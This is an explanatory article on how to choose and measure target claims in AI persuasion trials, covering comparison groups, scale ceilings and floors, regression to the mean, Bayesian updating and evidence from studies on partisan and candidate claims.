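# Choosing target claims for AI persuasion trials: true, false, polarized and low-salience propositions

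## What a target claim is and how a trial measures persuasion

An AI persuasion trial is a randomized experiment that measures how much a conversation with an AI system changes what people think about a particular statement, called the target claim. The system is usually a chatbot built on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Participants rate how much they agree with the claim, and the AI argues for or against it. AI companies, government institutes and universities run these trials to find out whether chatbots could sway voters, spread falsehoods or talk people out of false beliefs. Most trials report a headline number, such as "9 points", which depends on the claim as well as the chatbot.

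### One trial from start to finish

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large trials with adults in the United Kingdom that followed a fairly typical procedure. A participant reads a consent form, which mentions that she may talk to an AI model, and answers some questions about herself. The software then assigns her one political issue at random. She rates her agreement on that issue from 0 to 100, using three items, and writes a few lines on why she holds her view. She then talks with an LLM instructed to persuade her of a stance that the researchers chose beforehand. The conversation lasts between two and ten turns (the average was seven turns and nine minutes). Afterwards she answers the same items again, explains any change and reads a debrief.

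Her belief change is the second rating minus the first, with a sign that makes movement toward the AI's side positive:

belief change = s × (second rating − first rating)

Here s is +1 if the AI argues for the claim and −1 if it argues against it. Someone who goes from 40 to 52 has a belief change of +12 if the AI argued for the claim and −12 if it argued against it.

Survey researchers call this a pre–post design. In *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, Liu and Zhang (2026) distinish it from the within-subject design, in which each person goes through both conditions and gives a rating after each. Within-subject designs are poorly suited to persuasion because a person convinced by the first conversation brings that changed view into the second condition. Liu and Zhang show that pooling the two rounds gives the true effect plus half of the "carryover gap", the difference in average leftover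 influence between the two orders. Suppose the true effect is 9 points, and people who talk to the AI first retain 6 of those points when they reach the comparison task, while people who do the comparison task first carry nothing over. The gap is then −6, so the pooled estimate is 9 − 3 = 6 points.

### The comparison group

Ratings move even when nobody argues. Some people reconsider because they have just had to explain themselves, and some guess what the researchers hope to see. Others clicked unusually low the first time and land nearer their usual answer the second time, a drift that statisticians call regression to the mean. So researchers randomly assign some participants to a group that gets no persuasion on the claim, and subtract whatever happens there. With invented numbers:

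| Group | Mean first rating | Mean second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a persuading AI | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Comparison group | 50 | 53 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is 12 − 3 = 9 points. Without the second row, a reader would attribute all 12 points to the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues instead estimate the same effect by comparing the second ratings across groups, which works because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start. They use the first ratings only to make the estimate more precise.

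The comparison group's activity determines which effects the subtraction removes. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of how LLMs influence views on policy proposals, a quarter of participants chatted with the LLM about travel. Six of the study's twelve topics concerned chatbots themselves, so merely using one might have changed a person's mind, and subtracting the travel group's results removes any such effect. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes a trial of spoken conversations about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, in which the comparison group recorded their own views with no AI present. That subtracts the effect of thinking the question through but leaves in any effect of talking to a machine. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, showed their comparison group an unrelated video (on one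 issue, some saw a blank page).

A "control" group can also be one that the AI tries to persuade. In the trials behind *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), every participant talked to an LLM that tried to shift their view, and the control group got no warning beforehand. The difference between those groups is the effect of the warning rather than the effect of the AI.

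In an early trial by the AI developer Anthropic, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), participants rated a claim from 1 to 7, read one written argument of about 250 words, and rated the claim again. As a control, the researchers showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Those ratings hardly moved, and Anthropic concluded that its control had worked. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a person who knows the freezing point of water has no reason to revise the answer, while a person with a half-formed view on the ethics of space exploration may revise it merely because the question is asked twice. A comparison group works best when it rates the same claims as the other participants.

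Asking people for their view both before and after a trial can affect the result, because the first rating can prime them to think about the issue in a certain way or make them want to look consistent later. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, found across six studies that asking twice tended to give the same results as asking once. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a larger test with 13,163 Americans and found that asking twice shrank effects by 20% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.5% to 28.5%. It also roughly halved the standard error, which would otherwise take about four times as many participants. Jordan and colleagues still recommend asking twice in most cases, and that seems right for AI trials.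 But their experiments used short texts and changes of question wording, so the 20% figure shouldn't be used to adjust the measured effect of a ten-minute conversation.

### What a point means

On a 0–100 scale, one point of belief change is an average shift across people of one hundredth of the scale. An average of 9 may mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that one person in five moved by 45 and the rest did not move. On a 1–7 scale, one step is a sixth of the range, or about 17 points out of 100.

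Chen and colleagues used a five-point scale but recorded only whether a person ended up on the AI's side. Their effect of 0.203 on an immigration claim means that about 20 more people in every hundred ended up on that side. This measure counts a move from neutral to mild support in full but excludes a move from mild to strong support.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which reports trials on real petitions, divides attitude change by the standard deviation of the first ratings, a measure of how widely people differ at the start. The standardized effect therefore depends partly on which claim is chosen. If people move by 10 points on a claim where the standard deviation is 20, the standardized effect is 0.5. On a claim that splits people into two camps, the standard deviation might be 40, and the same 10-point change would give an effect of 0.25.

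### Four properties of a claim

Researchers often choose claims for several properties at once. Anthropic picked 28 topics, such as online content moderation, on the hypothesis that less polarized issues get less public discussion and that people's views on them are less settled. That may well hold on average, but the properties are still separate, and an invented town makes them easy to distinguish. It has two parties, the Blues and the Greens, and a new dam that the Blues built.

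A claim's truth value is whether it is correct. A true claim can be as polarized as a false one. For example, "The dam cost more than its budget" is true, and the auditors have published the accounts, but the Greens affirm it and the Blues deny it.

Polarization is the gap between the answers of the two parties' supporters. A claim can be widely discussed and firmly believed without being polarized. For example, supporters of both parties in a town might all talk about last winter's flood and firmly believe that it closed the school.

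Salience is how much attention an issue gets in public debate and in a person's own thinking. The claim "The dam's turbines came from Norway" is false because they came from Austria, and low-salience because residents have never thought about where the turbines came from.

Attitude strength is how firmly people hold a view and how well it resists new arguments. People can have strong attitudes even about low-salience issues. For example, if nobody has proposed building a car park over a town's old graveyard, residents probably don't think about the idea, but most would still reject it whatever the argument.

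The strength of an attitude also differs from its extremity. One resident reads a headline about the dam's fish ladder, rates the claim 90, and drops to 50 at the first objection. Another has fished the river for twenty years, rates the claim 60, and stays there. Their first ratings don't show whose attitude is stronger, so researchers need extra questions. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, also asked participants how confident they were in their attitude and how important the issue was to them.

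Of the four properties, only truth value belongs to the claim alone. The other three depend on who is answering and when, so two trials with identical wording can test quite different things if they run in different countries or years.

### Factual claims and policy claims

A factual claim describes how things are, and evidence can settle it. A policy claim states what someone should do. One of the target claims in the trial by Chen and colleagues contains both kinds. Its factual part is that the US federal minimum wage is $7.25 an hour, which anyone can look up, and its policy part is that the wage should rise to $15. People can agree on every relevant fact and still disagree about the policy because they weigh low-paid workers' income against employers' costs differently, so a policy claim has no agreed truth value.

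This matters for measuring a truth advantage, the extra persuasive effect of arguing for a true claim:

truth advantage = effect for true claims − effect for equally plausible false claims

If an AI moves people 11 points toward true claims and 8 points toward false ones, the truth advantage is 3 points. Researchers can calculate this only for claims they can classify as true or false, which excludes policy claims. A trial can have the AI argue both for and against a higher minimum wage, but neither position can be classified as true. Factual claims that the evidence has not yet settled, such as forecasts, are excluded for the same reason.

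The requirement that true and false claims be equally plausible is the harder one to meet. Anthropic's arguments about the freezing point of water failed to move people toward a false answer, but participants already knew the right one, so we can infer little from the result about false claims that sound as likely as true ones.

Policy trials can still examine truth by checking the statements the AI makes. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 checkable statements from their conversations, and an automated check rated 81% of them accurate. This measures how accurate the AI's arguments are, but it cannot show whether people are more easily persuaded of true conclusions than false ones.

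### Who chooses the claim

In most of these trials, the researchers choose the target claim. Many people rate the same wording, so researchers can compare claims and repeat the trial later. But some participants have never thought about the issue, and their first rating is close to a guess. In their second study, Chen and colleagues chose only the issue, then asked for the participant's view and had the AI argue the opposite.

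Alternatively, researchers can ask each participant to name a belief and turn it into the rated statement, as trials on conspiracy theories have done. This makes the claim more likely to matter to the person, but it also means that everyone in the sample starts out believing the claim the AI will argue against. Such selection can change the result a good deal. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the average effect was 9.4 points across all participants and 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start, with no change to the AI. Part of that gap may come from the limits of the rating scale. With only one person per claim, researchers also can't tell whether a belief changed because it was weak or because the person was open-minded. Nor can they randomly assign whether the claim is true or false, because the participant chooses it.

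Persuaders can also choose the target claim. In some of the contests in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the human experts picked their own issues and researched them in advance, and the AI systems were still more persuasive. Letting the experts pick makes the test harder for the AI, but it also means they chose issues on which they expected to do well, so the size of the effect may not generalize to other issues.

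### When two trials disagree

The first study by Chen and colleagues gives a rare view of the same systems at work on two claims. They randomly assigned participants either to a claim about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states reserve for residents, or to the $15 minimum wage. The effects, as shares of people who moved to the AI's side relative to the comparison group, were:

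| Model | Immigration claim | Minimum-wage claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.209 | 0.141 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.190 | 0.117 |
| Grok 4 | 0.188 | 0.127 |

Replacing the most persuasive model with the least persuasive one lowers the effect by about 0.04 on either claim. Replacing the immigration claim with the minimum-wage claim lowers it by 0.06 to 0.07, whichever model is used. The models argued for the immigration policy but against the wage rise, so the second difference may partly reflect the side argued. The gap does not seem to be specific to chatbots, because human campaign videos also had a larger effect on immigration (0.135) than on the minimum wage (0.059, an estimate that Chen and colleagues adapted from an earlier study).

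Effects are harder to compare across separate trials. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared LLMs with human persuaders. The average difference was almost zero, but about 76% of the variation between the estimates was more than chance would produce. The choice of model, the format of the conversation and the subject area together accounted for most of that variation, though this result is fragile because it rests on only 12 estimates. The studies also used different measures, including 5-point, 7-point, 101-point and yes-or-no responses. The analysis sorted their subject matter only into broad areas such as politics and health, and did not record whether the claims were true, polarized, salient or firmly held. We therefore can't tell from it how much of the difference between trials comes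 from their claims.

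## Ceiling and floor effects on the rating scale

One reason the same AI gets different results on different claims is simply that rating scales end. Someone who rates a claim 97 out of 100 can go up by 3 points at most, however good the arguments are. Headroom is the distance between a person's first rating and the end of the scale toward which the AI argues:

headroom = 100 − first rating, if the AI argues for the claim

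headroom = first rating, if the AI argues against it

A person who starts at 85 on a 0–100 scale can move up by at most 15 points but down by as many as 85. When many participants start with little room to move in the direction the AI argues, the average measured belief change is too small. Researchers call this a ceiling effect at the top of the scale and a floor effect at the bottom.

Even when the average starting rating is near the middle of the scale, many participants may start close to one end. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of what happens when a chatbot discloses that it is trying to persuade, first ratings of the policy claims averaged 50.06 with a standard deviation of 25.69. Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, which is not much higher, so a fair number of these participants probably started close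 to one end.

### A worked example of clipping

Suppose each person has an underlying attitude that can lie beyond the ends of the scale. Anyone whose attitude is above 100 answers 100, and anyone whose attitude is below 0 answers 0. Suppose also that these attitudes follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 20, and that a conversation moves everyone's attitude exactly 10 points toward the AI's side.

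| Average underlying attitude | Share already answering 100 | Measured shift, AI argues for | Measured shift, AI argues against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | under 1% | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 88 | 27% | 6.4 | 8.0 |

On the second claim, 27% of people already answer 100 before the AI argues for it, so their ratings can't rise. About 19% start between 90 and 100 and rise by about 5 points on average before reaching the top of the scale. The remaining 54% rise by the full 10 points. The conversation worked equally well on both claims, but a reader comparing the average increases of 9.8 and 6.4 points would conclude that the second claim was harder to argue for.

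In the last column, an AI arguing against the second claim has plenty of room to lower ratings, yet the measured shift is still only 8 points. This is because someone whose underlying attitude drops from 115 to 105 answers 100 both times. If the claim were false, the gap between 6.4 and 8.0 could also be mistaken for a truth advantage.

Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, simulated this kind of clipping in before-and-after scores. With a true shift of half a standard deviation, as in the example above, the usual comparison of averages underestimated the shift by about 15% when 10% of first scores were at the ceiling, 28% when 20% were, and 39% when 30% were.

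The losses were much worse when scores also became more spread out. When the standard deviation grew by half between the two measurements, a ceiling that affected only 10% of first scores removed about 44% of the shift. Even with no true change in the average, the measured average fell by about 0.12 standard deviations, and in simulated samples of 200 people the standard test gave a significant result 31% of the time instead of the intended 5%. This could easily happen in a persuasion trial if a conversation convinces some people and annoys others, because the scale would record the drops in full but cut off some of the rises. A comparison group doesn't solve the problem, because its ratings haven't spread out in the same way.

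### Ceiling or real resistance?

Suppose people who start above 90 move by only 2 points. The conversation may have affected them but the scale had no room to record it, or they may have heard all the arguments before and the AI didn't influence them. Both explanations predict less movement among people with higher first ratings, so we can't use that pattern to tell which is right.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points for participants at the 25th percentile of first ratings and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. The researchers note that this may partly reflect less room for change among people who already agreed. For example, if a participant starts 5 points below the top of the scale, a human who would otherwise move them 6 points and an AI that would move them 12 would both produce a 5-point change, hiding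 the AI's lead. The ceiling can't explain the AI's advantage among participants who initially opposed the stance, because they had the whole upper half of the scale ahead of them. In the same trials, 48% of these participants supported the stance after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

Having the AI argue against the claim gives more direct evidence of whether a small upward shift reflects resistance or the limit of the scale. If people who start at 90 barely move despite having 90 points of room to fall, that suggests resistance. If they move a lot, the scale is the likelier explanation for the small upward shift. This isn't conclusive, because a person may be open to doubts about a claim but bored by further support for it.

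Confidence ratings can reveal changes in people who are already at the end of the main scale. If someone answers 100 before and after, but their confidence in that answer rises from 60 to 80, they have changed in a way the main scale didn't record. If their confidence doesn't change either, it is more plausible that they resisted persuasion, unless their confidence was also near its maximum.

A finer scale sometimes helps. On a 1–7 scale, a person whose agreement is really 6.6 has to answer 7, which leaves no room to record an increase, while on a 0–100 scale the same person can answer 93. But more steps don't separate people who are all past the last label. *Distorted correlations among censored data* gives the example of a question about how often people have suicidal thoughts. Most people outside a clinic answer "never", although some are more depressed than others, and splitting "several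 times a day" into smaller steps wouldn't distinguish between them. The solution in a persuasion trial is to change the claim. If nearly everyone fully agrees that schools should teach arithmetic, researchers can ask whether schools should teach two hours of it a day.

It also helps to look at the whole distribution of ratings, not just the mean. If there is a ceiling effect, more answers cluster at 100 after the conversation, while participants who started lower move normally. If participants who started at 70 don't move either, the ceiling isn't the problem. Researchers should check this separately for each question, since many trials average three questions into one score. A participant who answers 100, 100 and 85 averages 95, which seems to leave room for an increase even though two of the three answers can't go higher.

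The share of people who make large shifts can also need correcting for how much room they had to move. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were uncertain about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. In their first study, the average shifts were similar, but 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. First ratings averaged 55. A 40-point rise is possible only from 60 or below, while a 40-point fall is possible from 40 or above, so more people had room for the large fall. This probably explains some of the difference, but the imbalance in room seems too small to explain all of it.

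A more basic question is whether anything lies beyond the end of the scale. Wang and Li point out that some extreme scores are true values, such as zero for a person who drinks no alcohol. If a rating means "how likely is it that this claim is true?", someone who answers 100 is certain and cannot be more certain. The idea of a hidden attitude above 100 makes more sense for agreement with a policy, where "completely agree" covers both a mild supporter and a lifelong campaigner.

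### Regression to the mean

Ratings that are unusual for a person tend to move back toward that person's usual answer when measured again, and this becomes a bigger problem when researchers select participants by their first rating. A group chosen for very high ratings includes disproportionately many people who happened to answer higher than usual, so its average falls the second time even if nothing happened in between. *Regression to the mean* (2005), a guide for medical researchers, notes that the effect is more noticeable when measurements contain more error and when a study follows up only people selected on their first measurement.

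If the spread of ratings stays the same, the expected drift is:

drift = (1 − r) × (population average − first rating)

Here r is the correlation between two ratings by the same people with no persuasion in between. Suppose a claim has a population average of 50 and an r of 0.8, and a trial recruits people whose first ratings average 90. Without any conversation, their second ratings will average 82. A before-and-after comparison will therefore overstate the effect of an AI that argues against the claim by 8 points, and understate the effect of one that argues for it by the same amount.

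Recruiting people from the middle of the scale doesn't always avoid this. Suppose the population average for an odd theory is 15, and researchers recruit people who average 45. With the same r, their ratings would drift down 6 points toward that average even without the AI. An AI that moves people by 10 points in either direction would then appear to move them by 4 when arguing for the theory and by 16 when arguing against it.

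A comparison group selected in the same way drifts by the same amount, so subtracting its change removes the drift. Researchers can also select people using one rating and take a new rating as the baseline, so that most of the drift happens before the conversation starts.

### Choosing claims with room to move

The simplest way to avoid a ceiling is to pilot the claims on a separate sample and drop those with lopsided ratings. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) used an early version of this method in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. They tested whether larger language models write more persuasive messages by showing 25,982 American adults short arguments by 24 models on ten policy issues. Participants rated the issue only once, after reading, so the researchers had no initial ratings for screening individuals and could only screen claims.

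The ten stances came from an earlier experiment by Tappin and colleagues, which had tested short messages on Democrats and Republicans. The aim was to find issues on which messages had measurably moved people and the average attitude within each party was moderate enough to avoid ceilings and floors. The list was also meant to mix liberal and conservative stances, and more and less polarized topics. It included abolishing the electoral college, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and privatizing more of veterans' healthcare.

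This was a sensible choice for comparing models, because a more persuasive model can't produce a larger effect if ratings have no room to move. But it excluded every claim that almost everyone accepts or rejects, and every claim on which one party's supporters sit near an end of the scale, which will include many of the most partisan ones. It also excluded issues on which earlier messages had failed. The average effect of 5.77 percentage points, for a model of average size, therefore comes from issues picked partly because people were persuadable on them, and may well be lower for political issues in general.

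A party can have a moderate average even if its supporters hold extreme views. If they split evenly between 5 and 95, for example, the average is 50. After screening, the effects still varied across issues, with a standard deviation of 2.32 points. The effect was relatively small on affirmative action and much larger on veterans' healthcare. This variation could come from differences in attitude strength or salience, or from individual ceiling effects that screening didn't remove.

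### Choosing participants or directions

Researchers can keep a lopsided claim and instead screen for participants near the middle of the scale, as Costello and colleagues did by asking each participant for a theory they were unsure about. Everyone then has room to move in both directions, but the result applies only to undecided people. Costello and colleagues list sowing doubt in skeptics and entrenching believers as questions for future work. Screening also gets expensive when views are lopsided. If 10% of people are undecided about a claim, researchers have to screen about 10,000 people to find 1,000 participants. Those participants may be unusual in other ways, for instance because they follow the news less.

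Randomizing the direction keeps everyone in the trial. Each participant is equally likely to get an AI that argues for the claim or against it. Someone who starts at 85 can move 15 points if the AI argues for the claim and 85 points if it argues against, an average of 50. The average is 50 for every other first rating too, which makes claims easier to compare. Averaging across directions also cancels regression to the mean. In the odd-theory example, 4 and 16 average to the true 10.

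Assigning participants to arguments in both directions doesn't restore the movement that the scale cuts off, though. In the clipping example, the claim with an average rating of 88 has a measured shift of 6.4 points in one direction and 8.0 in the other, which averages to 7.2 when the true shift is 10. Each direction also gets only half of the participants, so differences between directions are harder to detect. With a factual claim, one of the two groups has to hear an argument for a falsehood.

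### Adjusting the numbers afterwards

Another approach is to divide each shift by the headroom. Physics teachers have done this for decades with test scores. In *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, Hake calls the result the normalized gain. A class that goes from 44% to 63% has gained 19 points out of a possible 56, a normalized gain of 34%.

Dividing the shift by the headroom can overcorrect badly. In the clipping example, the first claim has a shift of 9.8 and headroom of 50, a ratio of about 0.20. The second has an average recorded rating of about 84.6, which leaves 15.4 points of headroom, so its shift of 6.4 gives a ratio of about 0.41. The second claim now seems twice as easy to argue for as the first, even though the true shifts are the same.

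Education researchers have found a similar problem with normalized gain (Hake's g). According to *Effectiveness of flip teaching on engineering students' performance in the physics lab* (2020), Nissen and colleagues concluded in 2018 that the measure favors groups with high pretest scores. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) cites one study that found higher gains in classes with higher pretest scores, and another, by Marx and Cummings, that found a bias in the opposite direction.

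The ratio is especially erratic for individuals. A person who goes from 98 to 100 scores 1, the maximum, while one who goes from 98 to 90 scores −4. Marx and Cummings proposed dividing falls by the starting score instead, which turns that −4 into −0.08. But *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) explains that their version discards anyone who scores 100% both before and after. In a persuasion trial, those could be the most committed people in the sample.

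Trials that test whether a treatment weakens persuasion can use a safer ratio. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* found quite different amounts of attitude change on different issues, so it divided the effect of its warning by the belief change in the group that got no warning. If a warning cuts a shift from 10 points to 8 on one claim and from 5 to 4 on another, it has reduced persuasion by 20% on both. This works if the ceiling shrinks both groups' shifts by the same proportion, which is only roughly true. The ratio also can't measure how persuasive the AI was on either claim.

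Finally, researchers can model the clipping directly. A Tobit model treats most ratings as exact but a rating of 100 as "100 or more", and estimates the normal curve that best fits the data. Wang and Li apply this model to a memory test in which 96 people tried to recall 12 words on two occasions. A third of them recalled all 12 the first time, and 42% did the second time. The ordinary average improved by 0.18 words, while the Tobit model estimated an improvement of 0.38 words.

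In Wang and Li's simulations the method recovered the true shift almost exactly, but the simulated attitudes followed a normal curve, as the method assumes. Attitudes to a polarized claim may have two peaks, and Wang and Li warn that the estimates may then be unreliable. *Analysis of change in patient-reported outcome measures with floor and ceiling effects*, which simulates patients' ratings before and after surgery, found that a simpler Tobit model worked only when the groups had equal baselines, as in a randomized trial. When baselines differed, adjusting for the first rating did not remove the bias. A Tobit model may therefore be reasonable for comparing people who talked to the AI with a randomly assigned comparison group, but much less so for comparing Democrats with Republicans, or one claim with another.

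## Entrenched partisan claims

Researchers often expect people to change their views less on partisan claims, because they may hold those views firmly, already know the AI's arguments, or be loyal to a party whose position is clear to them. For example, a voter who has spent a year hearing about two presidential candidates may barely change her ratings after ten minutes with an AI, even if she rates both at 50 out of 100 and so has room to move in either direction. Some AI trials fit this expectation, but others found large effects on some of the most partisan issues in the United States.

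### How a firm belief resists a message

Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical account of how new information should change a belief. It treats a person's current belief, her prior, as a normal curve. The center of the curve is her rating, and its standard deviation (SD) measures how unsure she is. The message gets a curve of its own, centered on the position it argues for, with an SD that measures how unreliable she takes it to be. Her rating then moves by:

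shift = w × (message position − prior mean)

w = message precision ÷ (message precision + prior precision)

Precision is 1 divided by the square of the SD. Suppose a message argues for a position of 90 with an SD of 20, so its precision is 1/400, or 0.0025. Three people who all start at 50 would respond as follows:

| SD of the prior | Precision of the prior | w | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | +20 |
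| 10 | 0.01 | 0.20 | +8 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | +2.4 |

All three people give the same first rating and have the same room to move, but the person with the firmest view moves less than an eighth as far as the person with the least firm view.

Distrust of the message can produce the same small shift. If the person with a prior SD of 20 thought the message unreliable and gave it an SD of 40, w would fall to 0.2 and she would move 8 points, as far as someone with a prior SD of 10 who trusted it more. Researchers can't distinguish these two people using only ratings from before and after the conversation.

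### Arguments people have already heard

Pretreatment is political scientists' term for exposure to an argument before the study begins. Under the updating rule, it weakens later messages for the same position because the person is already closer to that position and more certain of her own view. Someone who starts at 50 with an SD of 20 and hears an argument for 90 moves to 70, and her SD falls to about 14. A second, independent argument of the same strength moves her only 6.7 points further, and a third moves her 3.3. If the second argument merely repeats the first, it gives her no reason to move.

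Campaigns usually expose people to both sides, which can leave the average unchanged. Suppose the same person hears eight arguments for 90 and eight equally strong ones for 10. Her rating returns to 50, but her SD is now just under 5, and one more argument for 90 moves her by only 2.2 points. A researcher who sees only her rating would think she is undecided and easy to move.

A small effect in a trial doesn't show that the arguments are weak. They may have changed minds in both the treatment and comparison groups months earlier, and the trial measures only the added effect of hearing them again.

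### Party cues

A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands on an issue. It may act as another message pulling loyal supporters toward the party's position. It may also make them discount arguments from the other side, which in the updating rule means a larger message SD and a smaller w. Only this second effect would make partisans harder to persuade.

In *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested whether people discount arguments that contradict their party leader. Their experiment had 4,531 American participants and used 48 messages containing arguments and evidence on 24 policy issues. The researchers varied whether participants saw a message and whether they learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leader cues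 changed people's attitudes, often by more than the messages did, but the messages worked about as well with a contrary cue as without one.

Suppose an argument raises Republicans' ratings of a claim by 5 points, and news that Trump opposes the claim lowers them by 6. Republicans who get both end up 1 point below where they started, so the argument seems to have failed, even though they would have dropped 6 points without it. On a familiar partisan claim, people know their party's position before the trial starts, so this cue has already affected their first rating and need not reduce the belief change that follows.

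### Partisans can disagree and still move together

In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Coppock draws on many survey experiments about American politics. He finds that people who receive persuasive information tend to move in its direction by small and similar amounts, whichever side they started on, and rarely move away from it. He limits this conclusion to information and excludes party cues.

An argument can shift opinion on a polarized claim without narrowing the partisan gap. If Democrats rate a claim 75 and Republicans rate it 30, an argument that moves both groups up by 4 points leaves the gap at 45, so a persistent gap doesn't show that opinion is fixed.

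The updating rule doesn't by itself imply equal shifts. If both groups had a prior SD of 5, the message at 90 from the earlier example would move these Democrats by 0.9 points and these Republicans by 3.5, because Republicans start further from it. For the shifts to be equal, Republicans would have to hold firmer views or trust the message less, which is plausible when an argument contradicts their party.

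Coppock's evidence also compares different people's responses to the same claim. Democrats and Republicans could move in parallel by half a point on a famous politician and by 15 points on an obscure regulation. Parallel updating therefore doesn't rule out that people's views move less on familiar partisan claims than on others.

### Candidates in three countries and a ballot measure in one state

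Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested AI persuasion on a familiar political question, which candidate to vote for. In the US trial, about two months before the 2024 election, 2,306 adults rated their preference on a scale from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). They named a policy issue or personal quality that mattered to them in a candidate, then discussed it with an AI randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump. Trials before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland used a similar design, with conversations about policy.

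The team also ran a trial with 501 people on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalizing psychedelic drugs. Strong opponents talked to an AI that argued for a yes vote, and strong supporters talked to one that argued for a no vote, unless they were in a control group. Everyone in between talked to an AI that argued for yes or for no, at random. This design avoided ceiling and floor effects, because nobody with an extreme view heard arguments for the side they already took.

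| Trial | People | Comparison | Effect on a 0–100 scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 2,306 | Two opposing AIs | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 |
| Canadian federal election | 1,530 | Two opposing AIs | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 |
| Polish president | 2,118 | Two opposing AIs | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 |
| Psychedelics, people in between | 193 | Two opposing AIs | 22.7 | 17.0 to 28.5 |
| Psychedelics, strong opponents | 99 | AI for yes, control group | 14.8 | 6.0 to 23.7 |
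| Psychedelics, strong supporters | 209 | AI for no, control group | 5.6 | 2.3 to 8.9 |

The Canadian and Polish effects are for an AI with the standard instructions, which some participants in those trials did not get.

Comparing two opposing AIs measures their combined effect. If they were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points in the US presidential trial, 5 points in Canada and Poland, and 11 points among people with intermediate views on psychedelics.

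Scale limits explain only part of the small US figure. Many participants started at 0 or 100 and couldn't move further toward their own candidate. But Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris AI could have moved across most of the scale, and they shifted by almost 4 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Without a neutral comparison group, some of that shift could be regression to the mean.

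The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris AI. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference in this rise between Harris and Trump supporters. This is weak evidence that the two groups updated in parallel. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.0 to 1.7 points, so one group could have moved much more than the other.

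Part of the gap between countries comes from what people talked about. About half of the US conversations concerned a candidate's character, and the estimates imply that these had an effect of roughly 1.9 points, compared with roughly 3.8 for conversations about policy. The Canadian and Polish effects are about 3.5 times the overall US effect, but about 2.6 times the effect of US conversations about policy.

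*Nature* published the referees' reports and the researchers' replies under the title *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. In the replies, the researchers suggest pretreatment as one explanation for the small US effect. Americans had already heard a lot about Trump and somewhat less about Harris, so more facts may have made little difference.

If the AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, it should have less effect on people who already know them. Two other findings fit this explanation. In every experiment, the AI had less effect on people who were more involved in politics. And when the researchers told it not to use facts and evidence, its effect fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

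Neither finding is conclusive. People involved in politics probably also hold firmer views, so they would move less even if the arguments were new to them. One referee objected that the no-facts instructions also told the AI not to use critical thinking, so it may have argued badly. The candidates in the other two countries weren't all newcomers. Mark Carney had entered Canadian electoral politics only that year, but Rafał Trzaskowski had come close to winning the Polish presidency in 2020.

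### Immigration, restrooms and the minimum wage

Trials on partisan policies in the United States have found much larger shifts than the presidential trial did. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The target claim was that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college fees that residents pay. Each participant watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the claim, or discussed the claim with the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

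Support for immigrants' access to benefits, averaged over this claim and two related ones, rose by 0.363 on a five-point scale after the AI conversation and by 0.349 after the teacher's video. Because a five-point scale has four steps, the AI's effect equals about 9 points out of 100, roughly six times the effect of each AI in the US presidential trial. Among the 3,412 people who returned five weeks later, the AI's effect was 0.206.

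A further study with 5,267 people added the claims that transgender people should be free to choose the restroom that fits the gender they live as, and that the federal minimum wage should not rise to $15. The second claim gave the AI a conservative position to defend. Real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and slightly more persuasive when the researchers used the full five-point scale. Results were similar among people who had initially opposed the position, which fits Coppock's finding and is hard to reconcile with the idea that partisans ignore arguments from the other side.

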